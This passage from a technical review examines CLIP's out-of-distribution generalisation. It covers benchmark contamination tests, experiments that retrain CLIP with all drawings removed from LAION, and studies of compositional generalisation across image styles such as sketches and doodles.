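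Concept counts can be used to build harder tests for models with undisclosed training data. Concept frequencies in four public collections correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97, so a concept that is rare in all of them is probably rare in a private web collection too. For the "Let It Wag!" test set, Udandarao and colleagues picked the 290 least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 images of them from the web. All 40 CLIP models they tested, including some trained on private data, did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose. Some of the gap may be due to difficulty as well as rarity, because a tropical kingbird is easy to confuse with similar birds.

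### Testing for contamination without the training set

Outsiders can't run a nearest-neighbour search on training data they don't have, but they can search a public collection that the developer probably used, or examine the model's output for signs that it trained on the test set. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tried both methods in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*. They tested four vision–language models on three medical benchmarks, for a total of 12 model–benchmark pairs.

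Their order-exchangeability test relies on the fact that developers often publish a benchmark as a file with its questions in a fixed order. A model that never trained on the file should have no preference for that order. Xu and colleagues calculated the likelihood that a model assigns to the benchmark in its published order, then did the same for 10,000 random orders. If k of the random orders scored at least as high as the published one, the p-value is

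p = (1 + k) / 10,001

For example, when k is 19, p is 0.002. A value this low means the model favours the published order more than would normally happen by chance.

Two of the 12 pairs had p-values below 0.01: Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans (p = 0.0005), and LLaVA-OneVision on the pathology benchmark PathVQA (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues then ran the test on BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. BLIP-2 also favoured the published order of PathVQA (p = 0.0016), so they attributed the PathVQA result to the way the benchmark groups questions from the same source, and withdrew it as evidence of contamination. BLIP-2 did not favour the published order of SLAKE-En, so the Qwen2.5-VL result remained as evidence of contamination.

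BLIP-2's results also undermined two other detectors. One flagged answers that were unusually predictable for one model compared with the others, and the second flagged pairs of models for which the same questions were unusually easy. On SLAKE-En, two of the medical audit's models had the same 25 easiest questions. Xu and colleagues first took this as a sign of shared training data, but BLIP-2 produced similar signals when they added it. They now advise against using either detector without a comparison model that is unlikely to have trained on the benchmark.

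Xu and colleagues compared the benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. The search flagged 19.8% of SLAKE-En's images with one embedding model and 4.2% with another. When they inspected all 20 images flagged by either model, they found at most one possible copy. The other 19 matches showed the same part of the body from the same angle, but in different patients. The models being tested did not consistently do better on questions about the flagged images.

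Better results are possible with the developer's help. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers add a few test examples to the training data at known rates. The model's behaviour on these examples shows what memorisation looks like, and can be used to estimate how much contamination has raised a score. Simple versions of the method needed no more than ten added examples. Wei and colleagues tested it only on language models, and outsiders cannot apply it to a model that has already been trained.

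None of these contamination tests can show whether a model such as SigLIP 2 was trained on drawings, and a model could pass them all after training on millions of sketches. The order test checks only for traces of a particular benchmark file. It also requires a model that assigns probabilities to text, which CLIP-style models do not do.

### Similar images that remain after pruning

The same limit applies when the training set is fully available. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images that were too close to particular test images, but not sketches as a group. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, their rule can delete similar dog sketches and leave sketches of cats, horses and teapots. The pruned collection still had domain contamination, meaning other training images in the style of the test. A model might learn what sketches look like from the cat sketches and what dogs look like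 from photographs, then combine the two. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP does this.

Their rule also matches only the nearest neighbour of each test image, not the number of images slightly further away. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had about 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the cut-off, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect these images to strongly influence CLIP's performance. The pruned model's 44.78% accuracy therefore does not measure how well CLIP recognises sketches when trained without them, and they do not claim that it does.

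A lower cut-off would not solve the problem, because the similarity score mixes style with content. A sketch of a dog may score as more similar to a photograph of a dog than to a sketch of a teapot, so a cut-off low enough to remove every sketch would probably also remove many photographs of the test objects. Removing a whole style requires a classifier that recognises drawings whatever they depict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not attempt this, partly because it was unclear how to classify cases such as tattoos and small sketches on objects in photographs.

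## Removing all drawings and paintings from the training set

Near-copy pruning left many other drawings in CLIP's training data. Measuring how much they help CLIP requires removing every drawing, whatever it shows, and retraining the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* to find out how much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions comes from domain contamination, meaning other renditions in its training set. Their paper includes all five of the pruning study's authors and directly challenges that study's conclusion.

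### Sorting LAION by style

LAION-200M has too many images to sort by hand, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled a sample and trained classifiers to sort the rest. One of them labelled 19,000 random images from the dataset as natural, rendition or ambiguous, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour, and then reviewed the labels. The same annotator labelled another 12,000 images, 1,000 from each of 12 ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. A rough classifier gave each image a provisional label, which the annotator corrected where necessary.

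The texture rule decides most cases, and a handbook covers the rest. A blurred or grainy photograph counts as natural if its texture is still visible, and so does a real object in front of a fake background. A stylised object on a plain wall or a bedsheet counts as a rendition. A tattoo is ambiguous if the hand or back it is on is clearly visible.

Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. All the annotators were among the paper's authors, so the check shows that people who know the rule apply it consistently, but not that outsiders would label the images the same way.

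The researchers used 13,000 of the labelled LAION images to train classifiers, 3,000 to adjust them and 3,000 to test them. They compared several methods, all built on a CLIP model already trained on two billion LAION images, and kept two. To find photographs, they fine-tuned that CLIP model to output one of the three categories. To find renditions, they used a density-ratio method, which trains a classifier to tell two groups of images apart, then converts its output into the ratio of an image's probability in one group to its probability in the other. They used a cut-off on that ratio to decide whether an image counted as a rendition.

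Two quantities describe how well such a filter works:

precision = images correctly accepted / all images accepted

recall = images correctly accepted / all images that should have been accepted

Mayilvahanan and colleagues set both classifiers to 98% precision on the 3,000 adjustment images. They put precision first because a drawing left among the photographs spoils the experiment, while losing a photograph only makes the training set smaller. At that setting, the first classifier found 41% of the photographs and the second found 35% of the renditions. On the separate test images, precision was 95% for photographs and 98% for renditions.

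Applying the classifiers to LAION-200M produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. The other 64% of the images went into neither set.

LAION-Natural is not perfectly clean. If 2% to 5% of its images were wrongly included, it contains roughly one to three million that an annotator would not have called natural. Some of those could be drawings, so a model trained on LAION-Natural may do slightly better on renditions than a model that had never seen one.

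### How many renditions the training sets contain

The same classifiers can estimate the mix of styles in any collection. At the strict setting of 98% precision, they give a lower bound for each style. At their default setting, they accept more images and make more mistakes, but give a more balanced estimate. An image counts as ambiguous when the two classifiers disagree. Each table cell gives the strict figure first, then the default figure.

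| Training set | Images | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 28.4% / 60.7% | 63.7% / 25.4% | 7.9% / 13.9% |
| LAION-200M after near-copy pruning | 187.5 million | 29.6% / 63.0% | 64.0% / 25.2% | 6.4% / 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 36.0% / 89.2% | 63.6% / 9.6% | 0.4% / 1.2% |

Even the lower bound for LAION-200M is about 16 million renditions, roughly 3,000 times the lower bound for ImageNet. The true number may be well above either estimate. The annotators labelled 4,978 (26%) of the 19,000 LAION images as renditions. If those images are a random sample, as the paper describes them, the default setting misses about half of LAION's renditions.

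ImageNet contains between 5,000 and 15,000 drawings and paintings. To test whether these were enough to teach a network something about drawings, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on subsets of ImageNet and on equally large subsets of the about one million ImageNet images that had passed a photograph filter. They found no significant difference in accuracy on any group of test sets. This result supports older studies, which assumed that sketches and paintings were new to ImageNet models.

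The middle row of the table shows why near-copy pruning reduced CLIP's performance so little. The pruning removed about 12 million images, but only about a quarter of the clear renditions in LAION-200M. At least 12 million clear renditions remained.

### Photographs in the tests of drawings

The test sets also contained some images in the wrong style. The table shows how the annotators labelled 1,000 images from each set, and how many images each full set contained before and after cleaning.

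| Test set | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition | Full set | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 119 | 859 | 30,000 | 15,847 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 14 | 937 | 50,889 | 34,564 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 104 | 795 | 75,759 | 36,020 |
| DomainNet clip art | 48 | 19 | 933 | 48,833 | 30,536 |
| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 146 | 720 | 53,201 | 14,957 |
| DomainNet sketches | 24 | 34 | 942 | 70,386 | 48,974 |
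| DomainNet doodles | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 172,500 | 59,353 |
| DomainNet photographs | 836 | 53 | 111 | 175,327 | 60,148 |
| ImageNet validation | 934 | 50 | 16 | 50,000 | 17,864 |
| ImageNetV2 | 945 | 50 | 5 | 10,000 | 3,604 |
| ImageNet-A | 974 | 19 | 7 | 7,500 | 3,244 |
| ObjectNet | 917 | 81 | 2 | 18,574 | 9,347 |

DomainNet has the most errors. About one in ten of its "paintings" is a natural image, and about one in nine of its "photographs" is a rendition. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list ImageNet-R among the test sets with at least 5% of images from the opposite domain. The classifiers' default setting gives an estimate of 9.8% natural images, which supports this, but the figure from the hand labels is only 2.2%. Most ImageNet-R images that are not clear renditions are ambiguous.

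The researchers cleaned the test sets by using the strict classifiers to keep only images that clearly had the intended style. This removed many correctly labelled images along with the errors. All 1,000 doodles in the hand-labelled sample were renditions, yet the cleaned set keeps only about a third of the doodles. Because the remaining images are the ones that were easiest for the classifiers to place, a model's accuracy on the cleaned set is not directly comparable with its accuracy on the full set. Comparing two models on the same cleaned set avoids this problem.

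### Accuracy with and without renditions

For the main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. The first was LAION-Natural. For the second and third, they replaced 13 million and 16 million of its photographs, respectively, with images from LAION-Rendition. The fourth was a random sample of LAION-200M. Each model was a ViT-B/32, one of the smaller vision transformers used for CLIP, trained for 32 passes through its image set. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

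| Training set | Photographs, full sets | Renditions, full sets | Photographs, cleaned sets | Renditions, cleaned sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| With 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| With 16 million renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

On the cleaned sets, CLIP recognised 39.6% of renditions after training on the random sample and 17.8% after training on LAION-Natural. The LAION-Natural model was 2.7 points more accurate on photographs, so it is not simply a worse classifier.

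The swap is better evidence than the random sample, because the random sample also differs from LAION-Natural in having many ambiguous images. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than one percentage point. The training set size, architecture and training procedure stayed the same.

Cleaning the test sets lowered the LAION-Natural model's score on renditions by about four points and changed the other three by about one point or less. The renditions score probably fell because the cleaning removed photographs and partly photographic images, which a model trained on photographs can recognise. On the full test sets, those images had made the model's transfer to drawings look better than it was.

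Shi and colleagues' regression did not settle whether LAION models' scores on renditions come from the renditions in their training data or from a broader ability to recognise objects. Here, two models with nearly equal accuracy on photographs differ by 23 points on renditions. A general improvement in object recognition would have raised accuracy on photographs too.

### The same gap at different sizes

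Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, and summarised each pair of models with a ratio that they call relative corrected OOD accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy after training on n natural images / accuracy after training on n random LAION images

On the cleaned test sets, the ratio of the photograph-trained model's accuracy to the other model's is around 1 or higher for photographs and about 0.4 for most sets of renditions. The averages in the table above give 17.81 / 39.58, or 0.45. By comparison, CLIP kept 89% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch after near-copy pruning.

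The ratio between the two models' scores changes little as the training sets grow from 4 million to 57 million images. More photographs make the photograph-trained model better at recognising drawings, but the model trained on the random sample improves in proportion. For example, if their scores rose from 8% and 20% to 16% and 40%, the ratio would stay at 0.4 while the gap doubled from 12 points to 24.

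Effective robustness, which compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy, shows the same pattern. On unusual photographs (ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet), CLIP models trained on any of the LAION subsets have similar effective robustness. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the LAION-Natural models have the lowest effective robustness of the LAION-trained models. Models trained with 13 million renditions match those trained on ordinary LAION data.

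Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that, without renditions, CLIP falls to levels "similar to what has been observed for ImageNet-trained models". Their detailed plots support the slightly weaker claim that LAION-Natural models are much closer to the ImageNet models than LAION-Rendition models are. The exact distances are hard to interpret because the plots use ImageNet as the only reference. Shi and colleagues found that this can make web-trained models look more robust than they are, and a model trained only on renditions differs from ImageNet even more than LAION-Natural does. In the DomainNet plots, the ImageNet models also had to choose among fewer classes than the CLIP models. The raw accuracies of the 57-million-image models avoid both problems.

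### How many renditions are enough

Because the researchers had separate collections of photographs and renditions, they could also vary the proportions of each. They trained models on mixtures of several sizes and plotted each model's accuracy on photographs against its accuracy on renditions. They chose the mixture whose point lay furthest from the origin as the best, giving equal weight to accuracy on both styles.

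The paper contradicts itself on the best ratio of renditions to photographs. The text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, but the plot's caption gives 1:1 to 3:1. The plot's labels are 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1, which match the caption if the first number stands for renditions and the text if it stands for photographs.

The limited supply of renditions makes the text's version more plausible, at least for large mixtures. Only 16 million renditions were available, so a mixture with three renditions for every photograph can't be larger than about 21 million images. At 57 million images, even the mixture with all 16 million renditions had about 2.6 photographs per rendition. That mixture did better overall than the one with 13 million renditions, so the best ratio at this size may need more renditions than were available. On either reading, the reported range includes equal numbers of renditions and photographs.

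Another experiment kept the number of photographs fixed and added renditions in steps. Models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. CLIP therefore learns something from photographs that it can use on drawings, perhaps the shapes and parts of objects, though much less efficiently than it does from drawings. Adding renditions also raised accuracy on photographs, but only a little at first and then hardly at all.

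Developers can get most of the accuracy gain by including a modest share of drawings in a large collection of photographs. In the 57-million-image set, the first 13 million renditions raised accuracy on cleaned renditions by 23 points, and the next 3 million raised it by only 1.3 points.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". They used milder wording in a 2024 workshop version, where they wrote that large-scale data "merely obscures" the problem. Their project page reprints the abstract with the word "illusion", but they write more mildly in its one-line summary that renditions in the training set significantly influence CLIP's performance on them.

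Researchers had commonly taken CLIP's high accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as evidence that it generalises to unseen styles. "Illusion" is a fair word for that inference, because more than half of the accuracy disappears when the model is trained without images in those styles.

The claim is too strong if it means that CLIP does not generalise to new styles at all. The test sets have between 200 and 1,000 classes, so guessing would score at most 0.5%. The LAION-Natural model scored 17.8%, about 45% of what CLIP achieved with the random sample. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that CLIP "does slightly generalize but much less than previously assumed".

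The average also hides large differences between styles. In separate experiments, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* trained CLIP only on natural images and tested it on the other DomainNet styles. Accuracy was 34.1% on paintings, 20.3% on clip art, 19.5% on sketches, 11.8% on infographics and 0.8% on doodles. Many paintings keep some of the colour and shading of a photograph, while a doodle shows an object in a few lines. CLIP seems to transfer a fair amount of what it learned to styles that resemble photographs and almost nothing to the most abstract one. A single figure for "renditions" therefore depends heavily on which styles a researcher includes.

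### What else the filter removed

The strict filter used to create LAION-Natural removed drawings, but also images that combine photographic and drawn elements, such as a collage or a photograph with a large cartoon in it. These mixed images could be unusually helpful because they show a model both styles side by side. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect them to improve performance considerably, and expect ambiguous images belonging to neither style to contribute little, but they leave the question to future work.

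The comparison between LAION-Natural and the random sample therefore measures the effect of removing both renditions and ambiguous images. The swap shows that clear renditions alone are enough to restore the lost accuracy, but they may not be necessary. A set of photographs and ambiguous images might do nearly as well, though nobody has reported that experiment.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not control which objects appear in each collection. If most web pictures of pirate ships are drawings, a filter that removes drawings also removes most of the pirate ships, and a model might then fail on a drawn pirate ship because it saw few pirate ships of any kind in training. Missing objects are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because they should also have lowered accuracy on the photograph tests, which cover largely the same classes, and accuracy there did not fall.

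The filter's low recall could also bias the result. It rejected more than half of the genuine photographs, probably including many that were blurred, heavily edited or otherwise hard to classify. These might have helped CLIP with drawings, in which case LAION-Natural understates what CLIP could learn from all of LAION's photographs. The leftover errors in LAION-Natural bias the result in the opposite direction. The paper does not measure either effect, but neither seems large enough to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

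### Larger models and other styles

Leading vision models train on far more images than the 57 million in this experiment. Perception Encoder, for example, trained on 5.4 billion pairs, about 95 times as many, and is much larger than ViT-B/32. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they see no sign that their results would fail to carry over to larger scales. They note that the ratio stayed stable between 4 million and 57 million images and that accuracy rose regularly across their mixtures. They also cite Fang and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, who found that effective robustness depends on the training distribution and hardly at all on the number of images, the architecture or the training objective.

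These are good reasons to expect a substantial gap in larger models, but not to expect the same ratio. If the ratio stayed at 0.4 for Perception Encoder, its accuracy on ImageNet-R would drop from 96.5% to about 39% without renditions in the training set, close to what a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores. But a model at 96.5% has almost no room left to improve, while one trained only on photographs could keep improving as its training set grew, which would move the ratio towards 1. Testing this would mean filtering a collection of billions of images and training a large model on what remains. The existing experiments used at most 57 million images and still took about 8,000 A100 GPU-hours for some 28 models.

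The researchers expect similar results for other domains because domain contamination is not specific to drawings. Their method needs only a small dataset labelled by domain. Such a dataset is feasible for renditions, which people can usually recognise on sight, but the researchers expect trouble with shifts that are harder to define. The change of country in Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs of shopfronts is plausibly one of these.

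A later study, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), gives indirect support. It fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and found that the model then performed worse on datasets that differ more from ImageNet. The paper considers this consistent with domain contamination, since a model that had learned to generalise across styles should not need to keep its memory of each one. However, fine-tuning on photographs could also damage a general ability to handle new styles, so the finding fits both explanations. Retraining without the style in question is a more direct test, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released their training sets, classifiers and models.

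## Varying which styles and classes are seen in training

A training set with no drawings is an extreme case. Most web collections contain nearly every style and nearly every common object, but lack many combinations of the two. One model may have trained on thousands of sketches, none of them of a saxophone. Another may have trained on paintings and clip art of saxophones, but no sketches. A sketched saxophone is "unseen" for both models, but they need different abilities to recognise it.

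One way to keep these abilities apart is to draw a grid with a row for every class and a column for every domain. Let T be the set of cells for which the training set has images. A model's accuracy on the cell for class c in domain d then measures

- domain generalisation, if T has no cell in column d
- compositional generalisation, if T lacks the cell (c, d) but includes c in some other domain and d with some other class.

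The study that pruned near-copies from LAION left open whether CLIP can generalise compositionally.

### Four training mixtures and one test

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues built such a grid for *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They used DomainNet and reserved 15 of its 345 classes for testing, including the axe, the banana, the lion and the saxophone. They picked these largely at random, with at most one from each broader category such as furniture or mammals. To test sketches, they trained CLIP on four mixtures:

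- photographs of all classes
- photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics and doodles of all classes, but no sketches
- photographs of all classes and sketches of the other 330 classes
- photographs and the four other styles for all classes, and sketches of the other 330 classes

They then repeated the experiment with each of the other drawn styles in place of sketches. The photographs came from ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet.

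Kempf and colleagues tested every model on sketches of the 15 reserved classes, with all 345 class names as possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.3%. They used the same network, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and the same training procedure throughout. When they added a style, they removed other images to keep the total size similar, though the set with only photographs was slightly smaller. They also trained a reference model on the fourth mixture plus sketches of the 15 reserved classes.

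The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, with the spread between runs.

| Training mixture | Sketches | Clip art | Paintings | Infographics | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 ± 0.7 | 20.3 ± 0.7 | 34.1 ± 1.4 | 11.8 ± 0.2 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Photographs and the other styles | 30.1 ± 1.4 | 27.4 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 13.6 ± 0.6 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the tested style | 19.2 ± 2.0 | 17.1 ± 1.2 | 31.4 ± 0.1 | 10.8 ± 1.0 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |
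| All of these | 28.1 ± 0.8 | 27.6 ± 1.5 | 34.6 ± 1.2 | 12.7 ± 2.0 | 1.7 ± 0.7 |
| All of these and the 15 tested classes in the tested style | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 36.6 ± 1.0 | 41.8 ± 1.4 | 18.8 ± 0.3 | 51.5 ± 1.9 |

### What other styles contribute

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. Accuracy on clip art rose from 20.3% to 27.4%. In each case, training on the other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the reference model. CLIP can therefore apply some of what it learns from several drawn styles to a new one.

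Training on the other styles did not improve performance on paintings, perhaps because many paintings already look like photographs. DomainNet's labelling errors also make the comparison less clear. Some images labelled as photographs are renditions, so even the "photographs only" models were trained on some drawings.

The benefit depends on which styles the training set includes. Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time to the mixture of photographs and 330 sketched classes. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches helped most with clip art. Each gain depends partly on which styles were already in the mixture, so the same style may help more or less in a different mixture.

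Images in other styles are also a poor substitute for sketches. A model trained only on photographs and sketches of all 345 classes reached 50.3% on the test sketches, six points more than the reference model. The total size of the training set was fixed, so images in other styles probably took the place of useful sketches. When Kempf and colleagues gradually added sketches of the tested classes, accuracy rose roughly linearly and matched the reference model only once all the sketches were included.

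Varied styles helped in most of the additional experiments. Kempf and colleagues tried two transformer networks, the SigLIP training objective and two larger base datasets, and other styles raised accuracy on sketches every time. They also raised accuracy on clip art, except with the base dataset CC3M, where it fell from 32.2% to 31.6%.

*Domain Generalization for Style-Debiased Object Detection via Label-Consistent Training across Multiple Styles* (2026) found a similar effect in object detection for street scenes. It increased the number of versions of each training scene from 5 to 21, counting the original, while keeping four per training group. Average accuracy on a different driving dataset and on foggy and rainy scenes was still rising at 21. The added versions were restyled copies of the same scenes, so the gain came from more varied appearance rather than new objects.

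### Why seeing some sketches may not help

Adding sketches of 330 classes to a training set of photographs did not improve accuracy on sketches of the other 15, even though the model could learn from them what sketches look like. Accuracy was 19.2% with the added sketches and 19.5% without them. When the training set already included the other styles, adding the sketches lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%.

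Accuracy on sketches differed by about as much as it varied between training runs, so the results are better evidence that partial exposure didn't help than that it did harm. The drop in accuracy on clip art was clearer, from 20.3% to 17.1%, when the training set had no other drawn styles, but accuracy hardly changed when those styles were included.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model took a shortcut by treating sketch style itself as a sign of the 330 seen classes, since every DomainNet sketch in training had a caption naming one of them. Sketch style would then make the model more likely to label a sketched lion "tiger", or any other animal it had seen sketched, and less likely to label it "lion". All 330 names were among the possible answers, so the model had many chances to make this mistake.

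To test the explanation, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with images from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not on the answer list. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with photographs alone and from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles. In a further experiment, they kept the new sketches and gradually removed classes that were on the answer list. Accuracy rose as the overlap shrank, with two exceptions.

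The result fits the shortcut explanation, but the replacement may not have prevented the model from learning the shortcut. A model could still associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched, but this would do no harm because those classes were not in the answer list. The new sketches also came from another collection and covered a different set of classes, which may itself have helped. A more direct test would keep the trained model and remove the 330 seen classes from its answer list.

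Compositional accuracy therefore depends on the answer list as well as the training images. Kempf and colleagues point out that developers often cannot avoid the overlap because they do not know in advance which names users will ask a zero-shot model to choose from.

Ordinary classifiers showed the same problem more strongly, so the shortcut does not depend on captions or on CLIP's training objective. Their accuracy on sketches was 27.4% after training on photographs and the other styles, but only 22.2% when sketches of 330 classes were added. When those sketches were replaced with sketches of classes outside the answer list, accuracy rose to 30.1%.

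The same experiments complicate the claim that captions make CLIP more robust. When a whole style was missing from training, the classifiers had higher raw accuracy than CLIP on four of the five styles, including clip art (30.8% versus 27.4%), and CLIP was ahead only on sketches. Kempf and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP is slightly more robust is based on effective robustness, not raw accuracy.

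### The failure on doodles

DomainNet's doodles come from the game Quickdraw. After training on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes, CLIP recognised 50.7% of doodles from the seen classes but only 1.7% from the 15 unseen ones. It had learned to recognise doodles of the objects it was trained on, but nothing about doodles that it could apply to a new object.

The captions were one possible cause. About half of them named the style, with words such as "doodle", and the rest used neutral words such as "picture". The style words might have caused the model to separate doodles from other images. When Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with only neutral captions, the final embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

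They then looked for differences inside the network. For each class and style, they estimated how much each neuron affected the model's score for that class, kept the most influential tenth of neurons in each layer, and traced the strongest connections between them to form a "circuit". On a scale from 0 to 1, circuits for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with 0.268 for the remaining styles. Representations in the intermediate layers were also less similar for doodles.

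A separate analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into a small number of active features. Adding other styles to the training set increased the overlap between the most important features of different styles by 4.1 percentage points in the sketch experiment and 7.1 in the clip art experiment. The models in this analysis used CC12M as their base dataset because the autoencoder extracted poor features from the ImageNet-Captions models.

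Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough shared features and circuitry. Their measurements are consistent with this but do not establish the cause. Doodles look unlike the other images, which could explain both the different circuits and the low accuracy. The similarity scores also do not match the order of difficulty, since clip art scores higher than paintings (0.281 to 0.266) but is harder for a model trained on photographs. Showing that sharing causes generalisation would require increasing it directly and checking whether accuracy improves.

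### More images or more combinations

With simpler images, researchers can control every pairing of properties. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on mostly synthetic images that varied in two labelled properties, such as a digit's shape and colour. If each property has n values, there are n² possible pairings. They trained on k pairings for each value and tested on the rest.

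When each property had three values and each value appeared in two pairings, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairings, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78% on new ones. In another experiment, where each value appeared in only one pairing, quadrupling the number of training images still left drops of 60–80%. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, more red 3s cannot show whether a label refers to shape or colour.

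Adding new pairings worked much better. Networks trained on 25–75% of the possible pairings reached about 60–80% accuracy on the remaining ones, and those trained on more than 75% exceeded 90% on most datasets. These estimates are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test images to choose the best version of each network.

The networks that generalised well had embeddings with a nearly additive structure. If this structure held perfectly for classes and styles, the embedding of an image would be the sum of one vector for its class and one for its style. A sketch of a lion would then satisfy

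lion sketch = lion photograph + tiger sketch − tiger photograph

because subtracting the tiger photograph from the tiger sketch leaves only the change of style. Uselis and colleagues prove that, when the class and style vectors are also sufficiently independent, two pairings per value are enough to train a linear classifier that recognises every other pairing. In these terms, CLIP's failure on doodles could mean that the step from photograph to doodle differs too much from one object to another.

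Pretrained models have only part of this structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models and found that sums of separate vectors accounted for about 40–60% of the relevant variation in their embeddings, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models with a more additive structure also did better on combinations absent from the final classifier's training, though the pretrained network may already have seen similar ones.

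### From constructed mixtures to web collections

Results for CLIP were more favourable in a web-scale study by Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They looked for test photographs whose combination of objects never appeared in a model's training set, although each object did, using the same kind of concept counts as Udandarao and colleagues. CLIP was about as good at finding the photograph that matched a caption when the combination was new as when it was familiar. Its success rose with the geometric mean of the objects' training frequencies, so one rare object could lower CLIP's success on the whole combination.

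This is compatible with the result for doodles, because objects that appear together in a photograph usually keep their ordinary appearance, while a new style changes how the object itself looks. Wiedemer and colleagues did not test styles because their automatic labelling could not identify them reliably. They also counted a combination as new if its objects had never all appeared together, so a new group of three could contain familiar pairs.

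Small constructed mixtures are most useful for finding causes. Kempf and colleagues could add one style, keep the test the same and attribute any change in accuracy to the new mixture. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to other datasets. In the comparison across base datasets, adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 12.2 points with ImageNet-Captions as the base, but by only 2.9 points with CC12M, which has about 20 times as many images and already includes many sketches and clip-art images. Without the other styles, adding sketches of only 330 classes lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%, but when the other styles were present, this partial exposure no longer did worse than leaving sketches out.

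Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation may explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy when Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned near-copies from LAION. This is plausible, since the pruned collection still had millions of drawings. But it probably also had sketches of the tested objects that were not near-copies, so the pruning did not cleanly test unseen pairings of style and class.

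A stronger test would sort a collection of web images by both style and class, then remove selected pairings and retrain. Kempf and colleagues proposed using LAION-Natural as the base for such an experiment but lacked the computing power to run it. Their existing experiments, with base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million images, took roughly 25,000 GPU-hours.

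## New test images made to be rare on the web

Kempf and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so they could control the training images. Outsiders cannot do this with a finished model trained on billions of undisclosed images, but they can make test images that no model is likely to have seen. Udandarao and colleagues came close with "Let It Wag!", which uses objects that are rare on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) kept the objects ordinary in *LAION-C* but distorted the photographs in ways they expected to be rare.

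### Noise, blur and compression in LAION

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found web images resembling examples from all four of ImageNet-C's groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They concluded that most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web images.

The search shows that LAION contains such images, but not how many. Labelling a random sample, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions, could give an estimate of how common blurred or noisy images are, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

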